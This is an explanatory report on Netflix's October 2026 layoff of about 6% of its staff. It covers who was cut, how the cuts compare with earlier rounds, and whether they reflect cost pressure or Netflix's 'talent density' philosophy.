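# Netflix's October 2026 layoffs: who was cut, and the competing explanations

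## What Netflix announced on October 14, 2026

On Wednesday, October 14, 2026, Netflix's two chief executives, Greg Peters and Ted Sarandos, told staff in a memo that the company was cutting about 6% of its workforce, or roughly 1,000 jobs. It was Netflix's biggest round of layoffs since 2022. Most of the cuts were in the product, technology, legal and human-resources teams, but several well-known film and television executives also lost their jobs that day, as The Straits Times reported in *Netflix cuts of film and TV executives hint at programming woes* (2026).

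The Wall Street Journal reported the news first. By shortly after noon in New York, CBS News, the Associated Press and Reuters had published stories based on copies of the memo. Netflix later confirmed that the email the Journal had seen was real, according to Telecompaper's *Netflix to lay off around 1,000 employees*. The company declined to comment further, according to the Associated Press story that ABC News published as *Netflix is laying off 6% of its workforce* (2026), and it gave CBS News the same answer.

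The memo was Netflix's only explanation that day. Peters and Sarandos wrote that the business was "strong and growing" and still on course to meet its full-year forecast, and that Netflix had to be disciplined about where it put its people and money. They also mentioned wider "organizational changes". Much of the rest of the early coverage may well be right, but it relies on anonymous sources or outside analysts' readings of the company's numbers rather than on Netflix's own statements.

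### The 6% and the 1,000

Netflix's last published headcount before the cuts was about 16,000 full-time employees, at the end of 2025. A thousand jobs would be 6.25% of that total, and 6% would be 960 jobs, so both numbers in the headlines are approximations. The Associated Press's wording, "nearly 1,000 positions", is slightly closer to the 960 figure than the flat 1,000 that most outlets used. If "about 6%" covers anything from 5.5% to 6.5%, the true count on a base of 16,000 could be anywhere from 880 to 1,040.

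The base headcount is itself uncertain because it was more than nine months old by October. The A.V. Club, in *Layoffs are coming for Netflix, too* (2026), equated a 5% cut with roughly 850 jobs, which implies about 17,000 employees. A 6% cut would then be 1,020. The 850 may have been a loose estimate, but a company of this size can easily gain or lose several hundred people in nine months, enough to move the number of layoffs above or below 1,000. The published headcount also excludes part-time staff and contractors.

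Netflix's memo probably did not give the figure of 1,000 job cuts, although the reporting doesn't settle this. *Netflix cuts about 6% of jobs in biggest layoff since 2022* (2026), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, attributes both the percentage and "roughly 1,000 employees" to the memo in one sentence. *Netflix to lay off around 1,000 employees, or 6% of the workforce* (Sunil, 2026) does much the same, citing a copy of the memo obtained by the business channel CNBC. Such attributions are loose enough to cover a percentage that the reporter read in the memo and a number of jobs that the reporter calculated from it.

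The second reading seems more likely, because none of the passages that reporters quoted word for word contains a number of jobs. CBS News had its own copy of the memo, and the only figure that *Netflix is cutting 6% of its workforce as its revenue growth slows* credits to it is "roughly 6%". The Associated Press wrote that the 6% was "amounting to" nearly 1,000 positions, which looks like a reporter's multiplication. It is safer to say that Netflix announced a cut of about 6%, and that news organizations calculated or rounded the figure of about 1,000 jobs.

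A third figure for the size of the layoffs predates the announcement. On Friday, October 9, five days before the memo, the news site Puck reported that Netflix was planning to cut about 5% of its staff, perhaps as early as the following week. KSL's *Netflix plans to cut 5% of its workforce, Puck News reports* attributes Puck's information to people familiar with the matter. Manfredi (2026), in *Netflix Planning Layoffs Targeting 5% of Its Workforce*, relayed the same report for the trade site TheWrap. Puck had the timing right and the size slightly low. Outsiders cannot tell whether the plan grew over the weekend or the sources were rounding. The Journal was first to report the announcement, but Puck had already made the plan public.

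### The company and the people who run it

Netflix depends on monthly subscriptions. It has been trying to broaden that base with a cheaper, ad-supported tier, live programming and games, but Ross Benes, an analyst at eMarketer, told Reuters that the company had yet to find another major source of revenue. He also thought the subscription business could be nearing its limit. Sunil, citing CNBC, noted that much of the recent subscriber growth came from the cheaper tier and a crackdown on password sharing.

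Netflix was financially healthy before the layoffs. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 13% from a year earlier to $12.56 billion, and its profit rose 9% to $3.4 billion. Its shares had still fallen by around 25% since the start of the year. They rose 0.7% on the day of the layoffs.

Four financial terms recur in the arguments about why Netflix made the cuts:

- Operating margin is operating profit (what remains of revenue after the costs of running the business, before interest and tax) as a percentage of revenue.
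- A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so a margin that goes from 30% to 31% has risen by 100 basis points.
- Guidance is a company's published forecast of its own results.
- Engagement is how much subscribers watch, usually measured in hours viewed.

Netflix's second-quarter profit of $3.4 billion is what was left after interest and tax, so dividing it by the quarter's $12.56 billion of revenue gives a net margin of 27%, not the operating margin. Netflix also gives guidance for both the quarter and the year. Its third-quarter guidance had been below what Wall Street expected, but that does not contradict the memo's reassurance, which was about the full year.

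The October layoffs affected the parts of Netflix where its co-CEOs, Peters and Sarandos, built their careers. Sarandos came up through content, which commissions and buys films and series, and the film and television executives who left came from that side. Peters came up through product and operations, which builds and runs the streaming service, and product and technology were among the hardest-hit teams. TheWrap's *Netflix Product Team Hit With Layoffs*, a report on an earlier and much smaller cut, put the product division at 6,000 people, or about three in every eight employees if the total was then 16,000.

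Netflix competes with similar subscription services and with free ones. The streaming guide JustWatch puts Netflix's market share at 19%, with Amazon's Prime Video and Disney+ close behind. This figure is a rough measure of standing, not a share of industry revenue. The free services YouTube and TikTok rely on videos that users make, so they avoid much of what Netflix spends on programming, and YouTube has been taking a growing share of both viewing and advertising. This is why investors now watch engagement closely. A subscriber who spends the evening on YouTube still pays Netflix that month, but has less reason to keep paying and sees fewer of Netflix's advertisements.

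### The failed bid for Warner Bros.

Ten months before the layoffs, in late 2025, Netflix agreed to buy the studios and streaming business of Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of HBO Max, for $82.7 billion. That is more than a year and a half of Netflix's revenue at the second quarter's rate. Warner's board accepted, but Paramount Skydance then made a rival offer.

Staff were uneasy about the Warner Bros. deal, and Peters and Sarandos wrote to them in December 2025. They said the two businesses did not overlap and no studios would close, as Bloomberg reported in *Netflix CEOs Seek to Reassure Staff About Warner Bros. Deal* (2025). Netflix published the letter on its internal blog and in a securities filing. The promise concerned the effects of a merger that never took place, so the October cuts did not break it, though that may not have reassured employees who had read the letter.

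Netflix dropped its bid in February 2026 and received a $2.8 billion breakup fee, the compensation due to a buyer when an agreed deal collapses in favor of another bidder. The fee equaled about four fifths of what Netflix earned in the second quarter, so the failed bid did not leave a shortfall that Netflix had to cover by cutting 1,000 jobs.

The damage, if there was any, lay elsewhere. According to Reuters, the failed pursuit deepened doubts about the company's strategy. It also left Warner to a competitor. Paramount completed its purchase in early October, about a week before the layoffs, and the combined company, now called Skydance, plans to merge HBO Max and Paramount+ into a single service over time. (The Associated Press values the purchase at $81 billion and Reuters at $110 billion. The likeliest reason for the gap is that the larger figure includes Warner's debts.)

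### The order of events in October

The layoffs came in the middle of a two-week period in which Netflix also replaced its content chief, the executive in charge of its films and series, and reported its third-quarter results.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, October 9 | Puck reports that Netflix plans to cut about 5% of its staff |
| Monday, October 12 | Content chief Bela Bajaria learns that she is losing her job |
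| Wednesday, October 14 | Peters and Sarandos send the memo announcing the layoffs |
| Thursday, October 15 | News that Peter Rice will replace Bajaria becomes public |
| Tuesday, October 20 | Netflix reports its third-quarter results |
| Monday, October 26 | Rice starts work |

Reporters who wrote on October 14 had the memo and the second-quarter results. The third-quarter results were still six days away, and news of Bajaria's successor came the next day. Explanations from that first afternoon rely heavily on slowing growth, partly because that was the evidence available.

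Bajaria's departure was separate from the layoffs, although both happened in the same week. She heard she was losing her post two days before the memo went out, and Netflix replaced her at once rather than eliminating the job. mxdwn Movies' *Massive Netflix Layoffs Include Top Executives, Following Lowest Quarterly Revenue* (2026), published on October 28, counts her among the people laid off, in an item about a town-hall meeting at which the co-CEOs discussed the cuts with staff. The same item dates the layoffs to the previous week, when they were two weeks old, so it is a weak source for detail.

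## Which teams and people lost their jobs

Peters and Sarandos wrote in a memo that Netflix would let go of roughly 6% of its staff, "with the greatest impact to our product, tech, legal, and HR teams". The quote comes from the copy of the memo that the animation site Cartoon Brew published with Lang (2026), *Netflix Layoffs Hit Animation As Streamer Cuts 1,000 Jobs*. Netflix has not given a breakdown by team, rank or country.

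"Greatest impact" could mean that the four teams lost the most people or that they lost the largest share of their people. Reporters changed the meaning when they paraphrased it. Reuters, in the version that Pakistan's Express Tribune published, wrote that the "bulk" of the cuts were in those teams. The CBS News summary line mentioned only the four teams, although film and television staff lost their jobs the same day.

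Product may have lost both a large number of people and an unusually large share of its staff. TheWrap reported that the division had 6,000 people, so an even 6% cut across the company would have eliminated about 360 jobs there. A 10% cut to the division would have eliminated 600, more than half of the total. Legal and human resources are almost certainly much smaller. If Netflix singled them out, the most likely reason is that they lost an unusually large share of their staff, even if the number of people was modest. Reuters may still be right that most of the lost jobs were in the four teams, but the memo's wording doesn't establish it.

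### What the four teams do

Product and technology have had the same boss since February 2, when Netflix promoted its chief technology officer, Elizabeth Stone, to chief product and technology officer. Her job covers product, engineering and data, according to Mediaweek's *Netflix slashes product team roles amid leadership reshuffle* (2026). The figure of 6,000 may include the engineers and data staff or only the product side. If it leaves them out, the two teams together have more than 6,000 people, and a 6% cut spread evenly would have taken more than 360 of their jobs.

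The product team decides what subscribers see and can do in the app. Its plans for 2026 included live voting during programs and games played on televisions. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in *Netflix layoffs reveal Hollywood-tech culture clash* (Mullick, 2026), the product teams also used data on viewers' behavior to manage trailers and thumbnails, until the marketing department gained more control over them.

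The division also contains a creative studio, which makes trailers for the app, promotional images and material for live events. *Netflix cuts jobs in product division amid restructuring* reports, citing Variety, that Netflix had cut jobs there earlier in the year. The people who lost "product" jobs in October could therefore include designers, video editors and managers, not only programmers.

The technology staff build and run the systems underneath: the ones that store and deliver video, recommend titles, take payments and place advertisements.

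Much less has come out about the other two teams, legal and human resources. No reporter has published the number of jobs that either team lost in October, or the name of anyone on those teams who was laid off.

### Rank and country

Ranks are known only for the laid-off employees whom the trade press named, who range from manager to vice president. February's small round of product layoffs mainly affected middle managers and administrative staff, according to Mediaweek's sources. Nothing published so far indicates that the much larger October round followed the same pattern.

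It is also unclear where the cuts fell. *Netflix reportedly cutting about 1,000 jobs in largest round of layoffs* (Betz, 2026) described them as worldwide. The television executives whose names are public worked in the United States, according to C21Media's *Senior TV and film execs on their way out*, but that may only reflect where Hollywood reporters have contacts. Employers in much of Europe have to consult staff representatives before large layoffs, so any European cuts among the 1,000 would probably take longer.

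### The entertainment cuts

The trade press identified eight people in film, television and animation who lost their jobs. Dan Lin, the head of film, and Bela Bajaria, the content chief, left within days of the layoffs, and many outlets counted them among those laid off. The table lists the two groups separately.

| Name | Area | Rank | How the person left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doug Belgrad | Film | Vice president | October layoffs |
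| Carolina Garcia | Original TV series | Director | October layoffs |
| Lisa Lang McMullen | TV | Director | October layoffs |
| Andrew McQuinn | TV | Director | October layoffs |
| James Oh | TV | Director | October layoffs |
| Jason Pan | TV | Manager | October layoffs |
| Aaron Davidson | Adult animation comedy | Manager | October layoffs |
| Dan Evans | Original animation | Manager | October layoffs |
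| Dan Lin | Film | Head of film | Separate exit, successor expected |
| Bela Bajaria | All films and series | Chief content officer | Separate exit, replaced by Peter Rice |

"Director" is a corporate rank here, between manager and vice president, and has nothing to do with directing films.

Belgrad, a Sony Pictures executive before he joined Netflix's film group, was the most senior of the eight and one of the first to be named. *Netflix Film VP Doug Belgrad Out as Part of Layoffs* (Chitwood, 2026) reported his departure on TheWrap by 7:39 a.m. Los Angeles time on October 14. Garcia had the best-known credits, having worked on *Stranger Things* and *13 Reasons Why*. Later that morning, *Netflix Layoffs* (Bastidas, 2026) listed Garcia with the other three television directors and two managers, Pan and Davidson.

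Davidson also appears in the reports about animation, so adding the television and animation lists together counts one person twice. Lang, citing The Hollywood Reporter, names Davidson and Evans as the two animation managers who lost their jobs, and adds that the extent of the animation cuts is unclear. It isn't known whether any artists or other production staff were laid off. Studios often hire animation artists for a single production, and artists on such contracts may not count toward Netflix's published headcount. They could lose their jobs because of a fall in animation work without being counted in the 6%.

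Netflix also cut staff in series development, independent film acquisition and publicity, according to the Bloomberg article published by The Straits Times. Their names have not been made public. Development staff work with writers on ideas and scripts before Netflix commits to making a show. Acquisition staff buy films that other companies have already made, often at festivals. Publicists arrange interviews, premieres and press coverage. Bloomberg gives no numbers for these groups, so we can't tell whether each lost a few people or most of its staff.

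Eight people are less than 1% of the roughly 1,000 who lost their jobs, yet they get much of the coverage. This is probably because TheWrap, The Hollywood Reporter and Variety write for producers, agents and writers, who need to know which Netflix executives can still buy a project. An executive who worked on *Stranger Things* also makes a better headline than a payroll specialist. Bastidas promised to update the television list as more names became public. That is a sensible way to report a breaking story, but the resulting list includes only people reporters heard about, so it isn't a representative sample of those who lost their jobs.

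The Straits Times linked the executives' departures to "programming woes" in its headline, but reported that the cuts fell more heavily on technology, legal, human resources and product. Someone who saw only the executives' names could easily conclude that Netflix was clearing out its programming department. The entertainment cuts may still be revealing, because senior people there have a lot of influence over what gets made, but those cuts are weak evidence about why several hundred people in other departments lost their jobs.

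### Bela Bajaria and Dan Lin

Bajaria's exit was strictly a dismissal rather than a layoff, because Netflix removed her but kept the position. Sarandos already had Rice lined up to replace her when he broke the news, according to *Bela Bajaria Was Fired Monday. Next Week Netflix Faces Wall Street* (Goldberg, 2026), a story for the Hollywood newsletter The Ankler.

Goldberg's unnamed sources say that Netflix meant to announce the departure separately from the layoffs because of Bajaria's seniority and because it was filling the post, which it was not doing for the people it laid off. The news leaked on Thursday, before Bajaria could tell the content staff, so employees learned of it from the press, as mxdwn Movies also reports.

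The leak came a day after the layoffs, so some outlets understandably combined the two stories. The A.V. Club's *Netflix dumps the person responsible for pretty much all its TV shows* counts Bajaria as one of the 1,000, alongside "the other 999 or so jobs". The error barely affects the total, but it makes the removal of an executive whose programming had drawn criticism look like a reason for 1,000 job cuts, most of them probably in teams that Bajaria did not run.

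Lin's exit is harder to classify. The A.V. Club's *Netflix lays off film head Dan Lin*, published on Monday, October 19, cites a Variety report that Netflix had laid him off at the start of the weekend. Lin had joined in April 2024, reorganized the film department by genre instead of budget, and reportedly approved 88 films. The A.V. Club and mxdwn Movies treat his exit as part of the layoffs, and Variety's sources also called it a layoff.

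Lin's departure, like Bajaria's, seems to be part of a change of leadership in the content division rather than a layoff. Lin left two or three days after the staff emails went out, and Variety expected Netflix to name a replacement within days, which would mean the job was not eliminated. The evidence is weaker than it is for Bajaria, because Netflix had announced Rice by name as Bajaria's successor, while Lin's was only expected. If Netflix instead divided the film job among other executives, Lin's departure would count as a layoff.

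Belgrad also held a senior film post, but he lost it on the day of the layoffs. Goldberg's sources say Netflix was not replacing the employees cut in that round.

### How Netflix chose people and told them

Goldberg reported that Netflix told department heads to identify expendable employees, and that no department escaped cuts. The two findings fit together, because if every head had to name some employees, the cuts would spread across the company, with heavier losses wherever the co-CEOs wanted them. It is not known whether each head had a target number, who approved the final lists, or how much performance, salary and the usefulness of the role counted.

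Managers asked to name expendable people may pick the weakest performers, but if they are asked to name expendable jobs, they may have to let very good employees go because the work is ending. Netflix's decision not to replace people and the memo's mention of "organizational changes" suggest that the company was mostly eliminating jobs rather than removing weak performers. But "expendable employees" is Goldberg's phrase, and nobody outside the company can be sure how managers understood their instructions without seeing them.

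Staff had some warning from the press, but none from Netflix. *Netflix Reportedly Planning Layoffs Affecting 5% of Workforce* (2026), a short item on the Los Angeles site MyNewsLA, relayed Puck's report the same afternoon. Employees then waited through the weekend and two working days until the notices arrived by email on Wednesday. Netflix closed the recipients' inboxes at 2 p.m. that day, according to Goldberg, so they had only a few hours to say goodbye to colleagues or pass on unfinished work through their company accounts.

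At the town-hall meeting that followed, Peters told the remaining staff that job cuts were over for the time being, mxdwn Movies reports.

### Severance and official notices

Netflix's severance terms do not appear to be public, including how many weeks or months of pay it offered, whether the amount depended on length of service, how long health insurance continued, and what happened to stock options. Even the total cost of the cuts would give only an average per person.

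Official filings might eventually fill some of the other gaps. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, as WARN Firehose's *Netflix Layoffs & WARN Notices* explains. The notice to the state normally lists the site, the number of jobs and the job titles. A complete set for October would show how many engineers, lawyers and recruiters lost their jobs at each American office large enough to require a notice.

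Netflix may not have had to file everywhere. The federal rule generally applies when a layoff cuts at least 50 jobs and a third of the staff at one site, or at least 500 jobs there. A 6% cut spread across several offices could easily fall below both thresholds. California is the best place to look for a filing because Netflix has its headquarters and main Hollywood offices there, and the state's law is stricter. It covers a layoff of 50 or more people within 30 days at a site that employs at least 75, with no minimum share.

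Since the start of 2026, notices in California must also state whether the employer will coordinate services for laid-off workers with the local workforce board, with another organization or not at all, according to *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN)*, a page from the state's Employment Development Department. Employers do not have to disclose severance pay in these notices.

Press coverage of the October layoffs does not cite a WARN notice, but Netflix may still have filed one, because the websites that collect these notices are incomplete and often late. One summer filing could be mistaken for part of the October round. LayoffTracker's *Netflix Inc* lists 59 permanent layoffs at 5808 West Sunset Boulevard in Los Angeles, effective July 14, 2026, with a notice dated August 13. A notice should come before the layoff, so the site has probably swapped the dates. Even then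 the gap would be 30 days instead of the required 60, so the entry needs checking against the original notice. WARN Firehose lists no Netflix notices for 2026, and its most recent is from April 2022.

The 60-day rule also means that people who have lost access to their email may still be employed, because companies often keep staff on the payroll through the notice period without asking them to work. If Netflix did this for staff covered by the law, and gave notice on October 14, their jobs would formally end no earlier than December 13.

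## How the cuts compare with Netflix's earlier layoffs

Netflix laid off about 1,000 employees in October 2026, or 6% of its staff, compared with about 450, or 4%, in two rounds in 2022. Many news stories accurately described the 2026 layoffs as Netflix's biggest since 2022, but readers could easily take that to mean the 2022 layoffs were at least as large.

The phrase "biggest cuts since 2022" probably spread from The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story and has those words in its article's web address. Reuters used almost the same words in a headline that BNN Bloomberg carried. The phrase doesn't necessarily mean that the 2022 cuts were larger, because journalists often use "since" to refer to the last comparable event even if the new one is larger. MobileSyrup's *Netflix lays off 1,000 people in biggest layoffs in years* (2026) avoided the ambiguity by giving the 2022 figure of around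 450 people.

Variety called the cuts Netflix's biggest layoff to date. Daily Voice's *Netflix Slashes 1K Jobs In Largest Layoffs Ever Despite Billions In Profits* (2026) also called them the largest ever, even though it credited the Journal with the story. They do seem to be the largest by number of people, but not as a share of staff. In 2001 Netflix laid off a third of its roughly 120 employees, or about 40 people, as Lichtenberg recounts in *25 years ago, Netflix learned a lesson about 'talent density.'* (2026).

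| Date | Jobs cut | Share of staff | Netflix's condition at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | About 40 | About 33% | Out of money after the dot-com crash |
| May and June 2022 | About 450 | About 4% | Losing subscribers, with revenue growth slowing sharply |
| October 2026 | About 1,000 | About 6% | Profitable and growing, but more slowly than investors wanted |

One doubtful record could mean that 2022 was not the previous high for layoffs at Netflix. WARN Firehose lists an undated notice for 574 workers in Salt Lake City under the name "NetflixCS", which may stand for customer service. That would be more people than Netflix laid off in May and June 2022 together. But the site leaves the notice out of its total of 459 workers for filings since 2010, and it names only California and Oregon as states where Netflix has filed notices. That total is close to the 2022 figure only by coincidence.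 Even if the Utah notice is genuine, 574 is well below the 2026 number.

### The 2022 rounds

In April 2022 Netflix reported that it had lost 200,000 subscribers in the first quarter, its first loss in a decade, and expected to lose another 2 million in the next. Its shares dropped nearly 38%, according to *New Netflix layoffs open old wounds for jilted employees* (Berger, 2022). Revenue growth had also fallen below 10% after a run above 30%, according to Frankel's *Netflix Cuts Another 316 Workers*.

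Netflix first cut about 25 marketing staff and contractors at the end of April 2022. Most or all of them worked on Tudum, a website that promotes Netflix's shows. On May 17 the company laid off about 150 employees, mostly in the United States. It said that slower revenue growth meant it had to slow the growth of its costs too, according to *Netflix lays off 150 employees in cutback after subscriber loss* (Wanna, 2022). On June 23 it laid off about 300 more people across the company and gave much the same reason, according to *Netflix lays off another 300 employees in latest round of cuts* (Niasse and Shaw, 2022).

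The usual figure of 450 is the sum of two rounded numbers. Frankel, citing a staff memo that The Hollywood Reporter obtained, puts the June round at exactly 316, which raises the total for the two rounds to about 466. He then adds the April cut and some 150 contract workers to reach "around 600". His figures add up to about 640, which is still far below 880, the lowest plausible reading of "about 6%" in 2026. The totals without contract workers are the fairer comparison, because Netflix's published headcount covers only full-time employees.

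The 4% figure depends on the headcount used as the base. Netflix's *Form 10-K* for 2021, its annual report to US regulators, gives about 11,300 full-time employees at the end of that year. But in the June 2022 memo, Netflix told staff that it planned to add about 1,500 people over 18 months and reach about 11,500, which implies a base of 10,000. Netflix's *Our Progress on Inclusion* also gives about 10,000 for 2021, so the company was probably using a narrower count for some purposes. With a base of 10,000, the two rounds would come to 4.7%, still clearly less than in 2026.

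The 2022 memo was much more apologetic than the 2026 one. Reed Hastings, Netflix's co-founder and co-CEO at the time, and Ted Sarandos wrote that they regretted not seeing the slowdown sooner, which would have let them adjust the business more gradually. In 2026 Sarandos and Greg Peters told staff that the business was strong. The trigger for the 2022 layoffs was obvious in the quarterly results, whereas Netflix's revenue was still growing at a double-digit rate when the company made the larger cuts of 2026.

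Hastings and Sarandos also promised staff a return to "a more normal course of business", and Netflix did not make another cut on that scale for more than four years. That is mildly encouraging for employees who heard Peters say in October 2026 that the layoffs were over for now. But the first large round in 2022 was followed by a second that was twice its size.

### Headcount since 2021

Netflix's workforce grew every year from 2021 to 2025, including the year of the earlier layoffs. The 2023 figure comes from Netflix's *2024 Environmental Social Governance Report*, and the others come from the company's annual reports.

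| End of year | Full-time employees | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11,300 | +1,900 |
| 2022 | 12,800 | +1,500 |
| 2023 | 13,000 | +200 |
| 2024 | 14,000 | +1,000 |
| 2025 | 16,000 | +2,000 |

Netflix's 2022 layoffs changed who worked there but did not make the company smaller. It laid off about 450 people and still ended the year with 1,500 more than it started with, so it must have hired at least 1,950, plus replacements for everyone who resigned or was dismissed outside the layoffs. Hiring nearly stopped in 2023, then sped up again.

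Netflix added 2,000 people in 2025, its largest annual increase since at least 2020. Cutting 1,000 jobs reverses about half of that growth. If headcount otherwise stayed flat in 2026, Netflix would have about 15,000 employees after the cuts, more than at the end of 2024 and about a third more than in 2021.

The numbers up to 2024 do not strongly support the explanation that Netflix cut jobs because it had hired too many people. Between 2021 and 2024, headcount rose 24% while revenue rose 31%, from $29.7 billion to $39 billion, so revenue per employee rose slightly. Overhiring is a more plausible explanation for the jump in headcount in 2025, but headcount alone cannot show whether the new employees had enough useful work to do.

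Much of the growth happened abroad. The share of employees in the United States and Canada fell from 76% at the end of 2021 to 68% at the end of 2025, when Netflix had 10,900 employees there and 5,100 elsewhere, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026). If the October cuts were proportional to staff in each region, about 320 of the 1,000 jobs would be outside those two countries. The June 2022 round gives some reason to expect a similar number, since 100 of the 316 people laid off then worked outside the United States, a somewhat larger share than the location of Netflix's staff at the time would suggest.

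### The product-team layoff of February 2026

Netflix made a much smaller cut eight months before the October round, laying off several dozen people in its product division. That was less than 1% of roughly 6,000 people, or fewer than 60. The first reports appeared on February 12, 2026, according to *Netflix Cut Dozens Of Product-Team Jobs In February 2026*, a page from the Canadian employment-law firm Samfiru Tumarkin LLP.

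The timing of the February cut suggests a reorganization within the product team. Elizabeth Stone had taken charge of the team ten days earlier, and its former head, Eunice Kim, had left the previous September, TheWrap reported. New bosses often rearrange the teams they inherit, and no senior product executives lost their jobs. The cut is therefore weak evidence that Netflix was already planning to lay off 1,000 people.

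That month, Netflix still expected to buy the Warner Bros. studios and streaming business, and its executives forecast savings of $2 billion to $3 billion a year by the third year after the deal closed. TheWrap reported that most of the savings would come from administrative and selling expenses and from duplicate technology systems. The October cuts hit similar kinds of work, which suggests a possible connection. But the forecast depended on combining two companies, and Netflix never acquired the second set of systems, so it could not have carried out the same plan on its own.

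The 59 Los Angeles job cuts listed on LayoffTracker came at least five months later, so they may be another small round, though the entry does not include a team.

### Talent density and the keeper test

Netflix's managers trace their well-known philosophy about dismissing people to the 2001 layoffs. Netflix was then a three-year-old business that rented DVDs by mail. When the dot-com bubble burst, venture capital dried up and the company laid off a third of its staff. Hastings and his head of human resources, Patty McCord, agonized over whom to keep and expected morale to collapse among those who stayed.

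McCord later recalled that after Netflix's 2001 layoffs, the remaining employees were doing twice the work and enjoying it more. Hastings asked her to find out why. Her answer was "talent density", the idea that a small group of excellent people outperforms a larger team. She gave little weight to the savings, and said people got more done because they were clear about the job and lost less time to friction with colleagues.

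This changed how Netflix hired once it had money again. McCord said that she stopped assuming a team of four engineers should grow to eight, and instead asked what skills the work required. Sometimes that meant replacing a talented person whose skills no longer fitted. Netflix would offer that person severance pay rather than a performance-improvement plan, the formal period many companies give struggling employees to improve.

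Hastings traces the keeper test to the same sorting of staff in 2001. *Reed Hastings says he learned why companies aren’t families* (Fore, 2026) quotes the question managers ask themselves: "if X wanted to leave, would I fight to keep them?" They can also ask whether they would hire the person again, knowing what they know now. If the answer is no, Netflix thinks it fairer to let the person go quickly. Hastings compares the company to a championship sports team, whose coaches change the players during the season, and says a company shouldn't call itself a family if it might ever lay people off.

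The origin story deserves some caution. It comes from the two people who chose whom to lay off, and they told it many years later, after Netflix had become a huge success. The 40 or so people who lost their jobs may remember 2001 differently. The business also recovered soon afterward as DVD players became popular, which would have improved morale on almost any team. According to Gina Keating's book *Netflixed*, which Lichtenberg cites, Hastings had started moving the company toward experienced executives, preferably with engineering or mathematical backgrounds, before the layoffs, so the layoffs may have sped up a change already under way.

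In a keeper-test dismissal, the manager decides against keeping one person and can hire someone better for the same job. A mass layoff usually removes the job itself, however good the employee is. Routine dismissals also happen a few at a time, without a company-wide memo. Outsiders have little idea how many there are, because Netflix's 2024 governance report gives departures as percentages by gender and race and combines resignations with dismissals.

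### Whether the 2026 cuts follow this philosophy

There is a decent case that the 2026 cuts reflect Netflix's preference for small teams of very strong employees. Netflix had to cut jobs in 2001 to survive, but it was making billions of dollars in 2026 and could have kept everyone. It had just added 2,000 people in a year, growth that a believer in small teams would distrust. Goldberg reported that department heads had to identify expendable employees, which sounds like the keeper test applied to the whole company at once. McCord's version of the idea allows for losing very good people when the company needs different skills. Hastings said in 2026 that after the 2001 layoffs he and his colleagues had wondered about laying off a third of the staff every year, though he called this impractical.

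The main objection to this explanation is that, as Lichtenberg points out, Peters and Sarandos ordered the cuts but have not described them as an effort to improve talent density. That doesn't rule it out, since few chief executives would tell 1,000 departing employees that they were less talented than those who stayed. But the explanation also fits the pattern of the cuts poorly, because it is hard to see why so many of Netflix's weakest employees would have been in product, technology, legal and human resources.

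Managers are also supposed to apply the keeper test all the time. If they had done so properly, they should not have had 1,000 people left in October whom they would not fight to keep. Either managers had become lax, which is possible after the hiring of 2025, or most of the people who left would have passed the test.

The 2022 layoffs are the best precedent, because Netflix had the same philosophy then and did comment on performance. It said the May cuts were "primarily driven by business needs rather than individual performance", according to *Netflix lays off 150 employees amid budget cuts*, a news story reposted on a web forum. A repost is a weak source, but its text overlaps with the statement that Wanna quoted. The 2026 cuts were probably also driven mainly by business needs. Netflix's culture may have made its leaders more willing to lay off 1,000 people at a profitable company, but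 the keeper test had been in use for years, so it cannot explain the timing.

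## Netflix's stated reason and the case for cost pressure

Netflix said it made the October 2026 layoffs from a position of strength, to direct people and money to its most valuable work. The main rival explanation is that revenue growth was slowing, investors were losing patience and the company needed to save money. The two explanations overlap, because a company that wants its profit margin to keep rising has less to spend on new projects when revenue grows more slowly, so it is more likely to fund them by cutting something else.

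### The reasons Netflix gave

In their October 14 memo, Peters and Sarandos made their argument in four sentences, which The A.V. Club's *Netflix axes 1,000 jobs* (2026) reproduces from The Hollywood Reporter. They called for discipline, said Netflix was on course for its full-year forecast, and promised to "continue to invest aggressively in high-impact areas", which they said meant "making focused choices across the business".

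The co-CEOs presented the layoffs as a matter of priorities and did not mention slowing growth. Their explanation is hard to check because they did not name the high-impact areas or say how much of the savings would go to them.

Netflix added little to its stated reason when it reported third-quarter results on October 20. It told shareholders that the staffing changes supported investment in its service, according to EconoTimes' *Netflix Forecasts 26% Fourth-Quarter Margin With Job-Cut Impact* (2026). On the call with analysts, Peters and Sarandos talked about a soft American market. The summary at the top of Stout (2026), *Netflix content shake-up and Q3 2026 results*, conflates those remarks with an explanation of the 1,000 job cuts, but the text below it connects them only with the change of content leadership.

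The memo's claim about the full-year forecast was accurate. In April, Netflix's *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) forecast 2026 revenue of $50.7 billion to $51.7 billion and an operating margin of 31.5%. In July, Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) narrowed the revenue range to $51.0 billion to $51.4 billion. The October forecast was $51.1 billion, only $100 million below the midpoint of the July range, with the same margin.

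On October 20, six days after telling staff that the company was on track, Netflix lowered its estimate of 2026 advertising revenue. The third quarter had been over for two weeks when the memo went out, so the co-CEOs probably knew by then that advertising was behind. The forecast for total revenue held up because subscription revenue had grown faster than Netflix expected.

### Where the money might be going

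Netflix had named its priorities well before the layoffs. In January, its *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) listed more varied and better series and films, and an improved product, among its aims for 2026. Otto (2026) noted in *Netflix post earnings review*, written for the research firm S&P Global, that the company also planned to spend more on its advertising business. At a Bloomberg conference in September, Sarandos said that live sports, podcasts and video games would help attract customers, though he thought original programming mattered most, The Straits Times reported.

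In October, Netflix also said it would offer more licensed programming and bring its ad-supported tier to 15 more countries in 2027. The first launches, due in March, cover nine European markets, Colombia, Peru and New Zealand.

Netflix may also have bought expensive sports rights that week. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Netflix Q3 2026* (2026) includes an October 13 social media post in which the research firm Hedgeye reported that Netflix had won exclusive rights to the 2030 men's soccer World Cup. The post is weak evidence, and it doesn't include the price or the countries covered.

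Netflix's total spending is rising. Its revenue and margins imply operating costs of about $31.9 billion in 2025 and $35 billion in 2026. The first figure includes a one-off tax charge of $619 million, and the second includes the cost of the layoffs. Excluding both, costs rise by about $3.6 billion, or 11% to 12%. An increase of that size means the company is still expanding, which fits the memo.

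There is much less evidence that Netflix moved staff toward its priorities. Goldberg's sources said Netflix was not replacing the people it laid off, and reporters have not described any transfers to advertising, live programming or games.

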